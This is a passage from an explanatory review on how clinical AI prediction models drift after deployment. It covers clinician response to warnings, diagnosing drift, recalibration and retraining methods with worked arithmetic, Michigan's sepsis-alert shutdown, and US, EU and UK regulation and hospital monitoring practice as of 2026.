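The results provide little evidence about drift, because CoDoC learned its rule for the English test from the same screening data that supplied the test cases. CoDoC receives only the confidence score, so it would accept a confident but wrong answer about an unfamiliar image if similar scores had usually been right. It would need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical, because the study replayed past decisions and did not change anyone's care.

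Deferral has since shown a large reduction in workload in another task. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) divided scans for liver scarring between a model and radiologists, and needed 74% to 92% fewer assessments by radiologists. The model was better at recognising early scarring, and the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. By contrast, *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a deployed chest X-ray aid and estimated that predicting when radiologists would disagree with the aid would reduce their workload by only 4.8%.

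### How clinicians respond, and what a warning should contain

A warning attached to a prediction works only if the clinician is willing to doubt the prediction. Challen and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for other evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. People are also least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. A warning beside a falsely low risk estimate would often have to work under all of these conditions.

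Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which a rule-based system for reading electrocardiograms influenced clinicians even when its advice was wrong. The experiment can't show how much a warning would have helped, but it is a good reason to withhold a prediction based on an impossible value, since the prediction itself may influence the clinician.

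If a model handles most cases for years and then hands an unusual one to a clinician, the clinician may have had little practice. Challen cites evidence, much of it from outside medicine, that people who train with decision support don't learn to work without it.

Challen and colleagues want developers to explain how a system communicates its certainty, but they don't propose a design. Only parts of one have a trial behind them. The Thai study tried sending refused images to specialists in real clinics, and Dvijotham and colleagues tested deferral without showing the model's opinion on past cases. The following contents for a warning are proposals that follow from the problems above:

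- the input that caused the warning, such as "potassium 40, outside the possible range";
- whether the system has withheld its prediction, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for a low risk;
- what to do next, and how soon;
- the result of any fallback rule, with a clear label that it did not come from the usual model.

The warning should go to whoever can fix the problem. A nurse can correct a mistyped potassium value, while a specialist is better able to read an unfamiliar scan. If a broken data feed removes the laboratory results of 50 patients, the engineers need one detailed message, and the ward needs one notice that scores are unavailable, rather than 50 separate warnings.

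A hospital could first run the warnings silently to count them, and then show them on randomly chosen wards. Comparing those wards with the others would reveal whether clinicians corrected more of the model's errors, how often they overruled correct predictions and how much longer patients waited.

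## Updating or switching off a model, and who is responsible

After a monitoring alarm, staff have to find out what changed and how much harm it could do. They can then leave the model alone, repair it or switch it off. Some repairs need no new outcome data, but retraining can need labelled data from thousands of patients and can introduce new faults.

### Finding the cause

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a three-stage check. Staff first check whether performance has fallen, which may point to concept shift or severe label shift. They then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally review how people assign the labels. The first stage needs outcomes, which can take a year to arrive. A hospital can inspect the data feed the same day, so it makes sense to start with the feed.

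Faults in a data feed can last for months. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports a computer scientist's account of a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. A hospital that recalibrated a model during such a period would fit it to the errors, and the predictions would go wrong again as soon as engineers fixed the system.

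Image models can also fail when the file format changes. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one retinal scan in three file formats and ran the same model on each. The pixels differed only slightly, but the model drew the retina with gaps in one version and missed the back surface of the eye's vitreous gel in another. Exporting scans the same way the developers did would fix this without retraining.

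A dated list of changes makes the search for the cause of drift much shorter. If the drift began in the week of a software update, investigators can check that update first. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that hospital IT departments flag every institution-wide change upstream of a predictive model. Clinicians would report changes that IT staff may miss, such as a new template for notes.

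Once outcomes are available, simple arithmetic can show how much of a loss comes from a new mix of patients. Suppose a model used to err on 6% of ward patients and 20% of intensive-care patients, who made up 90% and 10% of the total. Its error rate was 7.4%. Intensive-care patients now make up 40%, and the measured error rate is 15%. With the old error rates, the new mix would give

$$0.6\times6\%+0.4\times20\%=11.6\%$$

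The change in patient mix therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 7.6 points lost. The other 3.4 come from worse performance within the two groups, which could result from concept shift, a faulty input or a change in the patients that this grouping doesn't capture.

In practice, the causes of a drop in performance are seldom this easy to separate. Rotalinti and colleagues call working out how much each cause contributes an open problem. In their example, a sepsis model prompts early treatment, which simultaneously changes patients' physiology, the tests clinicians order and the relationship between inputs and label.

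### How much drift is significant

Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and abrupt drift days or weeks. Sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending the system at once, investigating and notifying the authorities. For slow, small drift in a screening system, closer monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update may be enough. An unexpected improvement is also worth investigating, since a change in the labels may have caused it.

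The size of the drift's effect can be measured as a fall in AUROC, a calibration error or the number of patients whose care would differ. The number of patients is the easiest to judge. In the earlier example of a disease that became half as common, patients with a stated risk between 10% and 19% had a true risk below the 10% treatment threshold. If 120 patients a month fall in that band, the hospital is giving 120 unnecessary treatments a month, and clinicians can say whether that matters.

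Drift can also matter when the predictions are still right. Under covariate shift, more patients may cross a treatment threshold because more of them are truly at high risk. The ward may then need more staff, even though the model needs no repair. The expert group also wants hospitals to consider fairness and data protection, because drift that barely affects average safety can still disadvantage one group of patients.

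The group advises setting warning and action limits in advance but gives no figures, because the tolerable error depends on the use. For example, a screening programme may accept more false positives than a triage system can accept missed cases. The panel's advice is sensible, but nobody has shown that two hospitals applying it to the same drift would reach the same decision. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but limits for action and corrective responses were weakly standardised.

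### Repairs, from the least data to the most

The case numbers below are rough orders of magnitude, and "cases" means recent patients who had the outcome.

| Repair | Recent cases needed | What it can fix | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the data feed | None | Infrastructure shift, new codes or units | Real changes in patients or care |
| Correct the intercept | Dozens | Label shift, or a treatment that lowers everyone's odds equally | Risks that are too extreme, and the ranking |
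| Recalibrate slope and intercept | About 100 or more | Risks that are too extreme or too alike | The ranking |
| Refit the same inputs | Hundreds or thousands | Concept shift in which inputs gain or lose importance | Changes that no input records |
| Retrain with new inputs | Thousands | New tests, treatments or diseases | Changes too recent to have data |
| Adapt to a new scanner | Few, plus many unlabelled images | Covariate shift from equipment | Diseases the model never learned |

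Under pure covariate shift, a model that already gives each kind of patient the right risk does not need updating. If it gives some kinds of patients the wrong risk, refitting it on the new patients can help.

The repair should be made where the change happened. If a new laboratory kit gives readings 10% higher than the old one, dividing its readings by 1.1 before they reach the model restores the old scale. Recalibrating the whole model would also change the predicted risks of patients whose latest result came from the old kit. At Clalit, the two kinds of result coexisted for 18 months.

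Recalibration leaves the model as it is and corrects its output. With $p$ as the model's risk and $p'$ as the corrected one,

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An analyst estimates the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ by regressing recent outcomes on the model's log-odds. Fixing $b$ at 1 gives the intercept correction, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds by $e^a$. Estimating both also widens or narrows the spread of the predicted risks.

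| Model's risk | 5% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected with $a=-0.5$, $b=1$ | 3% | 6% | 21% | 71% |
| Corrected with $a=-0.5$, $b=0.7$ | 7% | 12% | 25% | 62% |

The first correction lowers every risk. The second raises risks below about 16% and lowers those above, which is right for a model whose predictions are too extreme. Neither changes how patients are ranked as long as $b$ is positive, so recalibration can't reverse a fall in AUROC.

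Even one number takes some data to estimate. If $N$ patients have similar risks and a share $r$ have the outcome, the standard error of the intercept is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,r\,(1-r)}}$$

With 400 patients and 20 cases, the standard error of the estimated intercept is 0.23. If the intercept is off by 0.2, a correction based on those patients will on average add more error than it removes, so the hospital should wait. With 2,000 patients and 100 cases, the standard error falls to 0.10 and the correction is worth making.

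Refitting re-estimates every coefficient. It suits a change like the one in heart surgery, where some risk factors lost more of their importance than others, so adjusting only the intercept would overcorrect the predicted risk for some patients and undercorrect it for the rest. Refitting also needs far more data than correcting an intercept. The *C. difficile* model at Michigan was trained on 1,589 infections with 8,070 inputs, and there were 188 infections during its year in live use. Those 188 are enough to correct an intercept, but a refit on them alone would discard what the model learned from the original 1,589. An intermediate option is to recalibrate the model and add one or two inputs to the formula, so that only the factors known to have changed get new weights.

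Refitting a model on its existing inputs can't fix drift caused by something those inputs don't record. Suppose every patient in a group has a 20% risk, and half of them start taking a drug that cuts it to 10%. A model refitted on the old inputs gives everyone 15%, which is wrong for every patient. The hospital has to add the drug as an input and retrain the model.

Ong and colleagues describe a way to adapt an image model to a different scanner with few new labels. Their nearly ten-year-old model, which outlines layers of the retina, did poorly on scans from another device. They used it to label those scans, then trained a second model on the labels with distorted versions of the images so that it would learn to ignore differences between devices. In the example they show, the second model outlined the scan accurately. The method relies on the original model being right often enough on the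 new scans, because the second model would learn any consistent mistake as correct. A hospital would still need some expert labels from the new scanner to check the result.

### Comparing the repairs

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest comparison of methods for correcting drift in clinical models. Of the 4,457 publications screened, only 15 were clinical studies that had tried to correct for drift over time, and many of those tried more than one method.

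| Method | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | 7 | All improved calibration, often with no gain in discrimination |
| Refitting | 12 | Improved calibration in five, often no more than recalibration did |
| Updating the model step by step as data arrive | 6 | Preserved calibration, but did no better than recalibration where studies compared them |
| Combining several models | 2 | Both adapted to drift, but in one the combination did no better than either model alone |
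| Choosing among updates by a statistical test | 6 | The best choice varied with the data, the model and the severity of the drift |

These results favour trying the simple repairs first, but 13 of the 15 studies used logistic regression, and only two shared their code. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, but the review included only studies that had attempted a repair, so this is a poor guide to how often calibration worsens. Discrimination worsened in three of 12 studies, and all three used data from the Boston hospital that changed its record system. The evidence on how to restore discrimination therefore comes largely from one unusual event.

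*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, favors retraining instead. Its table lists 14 causes of shift and gives retraining as a possible remedy for all of them, but recalibration for only two. It recommends recalibrating first when a disease becomes more or less common. Recalibration would also be worth trying before rebuilding the model in several of its other examples, such as the spread of statins.

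Studies disagree about how much past data to use in a refit because they address different causes of drift. Guo and colleagues report that refitting on only the previous year's data protected the Boston models from the change of record system, since the older records used codes that no longer existed. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, however, refitting on all available data gave better protection against feedback loops, in which a model's wrong predictions influence the labels it later learns from. Old records are therefore misleading after a clean break in the data, but if the main worry is how clinicians respond to the model, records from before it went live are the most valuable because its predictions could not have influenced their labels.

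Davis and colleagues published a procedure in 2019 for choosing the smallest adequate update:

1. Collect recent patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Prepare a range of options, from no update through recalibration to a full refit.
3. Compare how well each one predicts on the recent data.
4. Choose the simplest option whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of the more complex ones.

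Suppose the Brier score is 0.082 with no update, 0.078 with a new intercept and 0.077 with a full refit, and chance could explain a difference of 0.002. The procedure would choose the new intercept. Guo and colleagues report that, in tests, it recommended more complex updates when calibration had deteriorated further, when there was a larger number of recent patients and when the model was more complex.

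Data from more patients make it safer to refit a model, but they also make trivial differences detectable, so a very large hospital could refit its model for a gain no clinician would notice. Setting a minimum worthwhile improvement in advance would prevent this.

Ong and colleagues argue that the choice of repair depends less on the source of a shift than on how far and in what way performance has fallen. This is reasonable for image models, where the main choice is how much to retrain. It is risky for models that use hospital records, because a missing laboratory feed and a new treatment can cause the same drop in performance but need entirely different repairs.

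### What retraining can break

Drift makes retraining necessary but also harder, because a hospital has the fewest records from the new conditions. Teams that retrain on a short recent period may fit the model to a temporary disturbance. Treatment prompted by the old model also changes the outcomes recorded as labels, so the new model can learn to rate high-risk patients as low-risk.

Retraining a model can make it less accurate on cases it used to handle well. Ong and colleagues used a model, trained on healthy eyes, that outlines the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. In eyes with macular degeneration, it mislabelled a detached part of the retina's supporting layer as the choroid. After the team retrained it on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, its outline in the example they show was close to an expert's. They ask how to retrain a model on diseased eyes without making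 it less accurate on healthy ones, and how many labelled scans each stage of the disease requires. Their paper is a perspective with sample images and gives no figures that answer either question.

Average performance can hide forgetting, where retraining makes a model worse on older kinds of cases. Suppose 70% of a hospital's scans now come from a new scanner and the rest come from an old one at a clinic. Before retraining, the model is right on 70% of scans from the new scanner and 92% from the old one, or 77% overall. After retraining, it is right on 90% from the new scanner but only 75% from the old one. Overall accuracy rises to 86%, but the model is much worse for the clinic's patients. Testing every new version on the same set of older cases would reveal this decline.

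A new version needs testing on patients who were not in its training data, preferably patients treated later. Suppose a team tests the old and new versions on the same 200 septic patients. The new version catches 12 that the old one missed, and misses five that the old one caught. Sensitivity rises by 3.5 percentage points, but a 12-to-five split could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.14). The five new misses are still worth reviewing, because clinicians may have come to rely on the model for similar patients.

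Frequent updates make a mistake more likely. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing its test and a hospital tests 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. In 2020, Feng and colleagues addressed this with a method that uses incoming outcomes to adjust how readily it accepts proposed changes to a model. Guo and colleagues report that in Feng's study the method approved changes safely while adapting to drift, but this was a single study of one kind of model.

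The alert threshold also needs checking after every update, because a threshold of 10% may flag many more or fewer patients once the model's risk estimates have changed. Running the new version silently alongside the old one would show the difference before it affects staff. The hospital should also keep the old version so that it can switch back if the update causes problems. Switching back won't help if the patients have changed, because the old version was failing too.

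### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

In April 2020, after nurses had complained of too many alerts, the clinical AI governing committee at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic sepsis model rather than repairing it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* is a short first-hand account, co-written by the committee's chair. The letter attributes the false alerts to changes in patients' demographics during the pandemic.

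None of the usual repairs was practical. COVID-19 was only weeks old, so there were too few outcomes to refit the model, and Epic's first version had fixed coefficients anyway. Raising the alert threshold would have risked missing more sepsis cases, and the model had already missed two-thirds of them at the existing threshold in the year before the pandemic.

The same earlier evaluation gives an idea of the benefit the hospital gave up by stopping the alerts. Over 11 months, 183 alerts were for septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so alerts could have led to earlier treatment for at most about 17 patients a month, or one in 38 of those flagged. There were far more alerts in April 2020, so the share of flagged patients who could benefit had probably fallen. These figures make the decision easy to defend, but they don't show how patients fared after the alerts stopped.

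The weak point was that the hospital learned of the problem from nurses' complaints. A simple daily chart of the share of patients with an alert would probably have caught the change sooner, and it requires no data on patient outcomes. The usual share was 9%, so for a hospital with 1,000 inpatients, a limit three standard errors higher would be about 12%. The share at Michigan and three other health systems passed 20% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case.

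Michigan had a committee with the authority to act, and staff complaints reached it. The letter recommends the same arrangement to other hospitals, and says clinicians who report a concern should be told the outcome. A hospital that switches off alerts can keep the model scoring silently and check later whether the scores have recovered. Michigan's clinicians have since received alerts from the model's second version.

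### Who must watch: the rules in late 2026

According to Rotalinti and colleagues, regulators give the manufacturer the main duty to monitor. Regulators use reporting duties and audits to check that deployed models are monitored, rather than watching them continuously themselves.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a medical device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the agency to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. A plan could cover yearly retraining on new scans, for instance, with a minimum sensitivity that each version must reach, but it can't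 cover an unforeseen repair.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025, and on 1 October 2026 it listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026 it also asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), one idea in the discussion paper is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. The discussion paper sets no policy and doesn't cover the predictive models that hospitals use for sepsis or kidney injury.

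The FDA does not regulate many of those predictive models. Owens and colleagues note that the agency has limited jurisdiction over much of the AI in health care, so for a large share of deployed models, the rules above leave monitoring to the hospital and its contract with the supplier.

Two European Union laws impose binding duties. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and assess data on their devices after sale. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, a class that Rotalinti and colleagues expect to include AI medical devices. Article 26 of the Act also requires users, such as hospitals, to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, and to suspend its use and inform the supplier if it appears to pose a risk.

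Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were all due to apply by August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety certification, which should include most medical devices.

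The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes 44 recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, they include change control plans like the American ones, standard ways to report and share performance information, and contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturer and hospital. The commission also proposed powers to withdraw approval from products that stop working and to penalise developers, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

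The government accepted all 44 recommendations in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this does not immediately change the law, although stronger checks after approval are among the ten priorities for the coming year. Until Parliament or the regulator acts, existing device law and data protection law apply. The UK's data protection authority has advised that unmonitored drift can make the use of personal data unfair under data protection law.

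| | Binding now | Draft, planned or not yet in effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Device law, including pre-approved change plans | FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices; ideas for generative devices |
| European Union | Monitoring duties under the Medical Device Regulation | High-risk duties under the AI Act, from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Existing device law and data protection law | The 44 accepted recommendations |

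Most of the models described so far do not learn or adapt after deployment, although the MHRA's chief executive told the BBC that AI products differ from other devices because "they learn, they adapt, they drift". Patients, tests and records change while these models stay the same, so a rule that requires review only when the manufacturer alters the software would miss most drift. Duties to monitor models cover that gap if somebody enforces and pays for them. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, attaches this condition to the new rules in all three jurisdictions.

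A duty on manufacturers is also hard to fulfil in practice, because the manufacturer knows how the model works but the hospital holds the live data and the outcomes, and each needs the other's information. Responsibility is even less clear for the second version of the Epic sepsis model. Epic designed it and each hospital trained it on its own records, so either could be at fault if it fails. In a British call for evidence that drew 761 responses, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents said the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. Many clinicians also did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which they report side effects of medicines, already covers AI devices.

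### Who watches in practice

Interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals do much less than any of these rules call for. They spoke to 21 people, mostly in the United States: ten clinical informaticians, five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure, usually one that someone had discovered by chance. None described a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan.

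The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre said that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, but that the centre then began checking models once a year. Another interviewee described deploying a tool and comparing its performance with the published figures at some later point. A third interviewee's team had more advanced monitoring, with charts that account for differences between Mondays and Fridays. When a measurement crosses a limit, that team first tries retraining the model and changing its thresholds, then builds new inputs if those fail.

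Researchers, IT departments and clinicians all had reasons to leave the maintenance of a deployed model to someone else. One machine-learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's role to make sure a deployment goes well. IT departments were too busy keeping older software running. Clinicians see the model's output every day, but one nurse may notice an error in one patient and a colleague a similar error months later, with nobody to connect the two. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch errors with taking every player except the goalkeeper off the field. People who learn to maintain a model often leave for better-paid work.

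Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, and suggest that it partly suits hospitals, which may escape liability for harms they never detected. The interviews are better evidence that the vacuum exists than that it suits hospitals. Interviewees said that institutions put speed ahead of maintenance for fear of being left behind, but they also described shortages of money, staff and suitable tools, which would lead to the same neglect even if hospitals had no wish to remain ignorant. All 21 interviewees had some involvement in academic research, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't show how common any practice is. Small hospitals without research departments are unlikely to be doing better.

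An informatician made the most concrete proposal in the interviews, which was to copy the American rules for hospital laboratories. Under these rules, a laboratory must validate even FDA-approved tests locally, appoint a director who is responsible for the quality of its work, and undergo inspections. Similar rules for prediction models would make one named person at each hospital responsible for checking a model before use, continuing to check it, and documenting the results. The researcher who had ruled out both researchers and IT departments similarly thought that no existing job fits and that hospitals may have to create a new, well-paid one.
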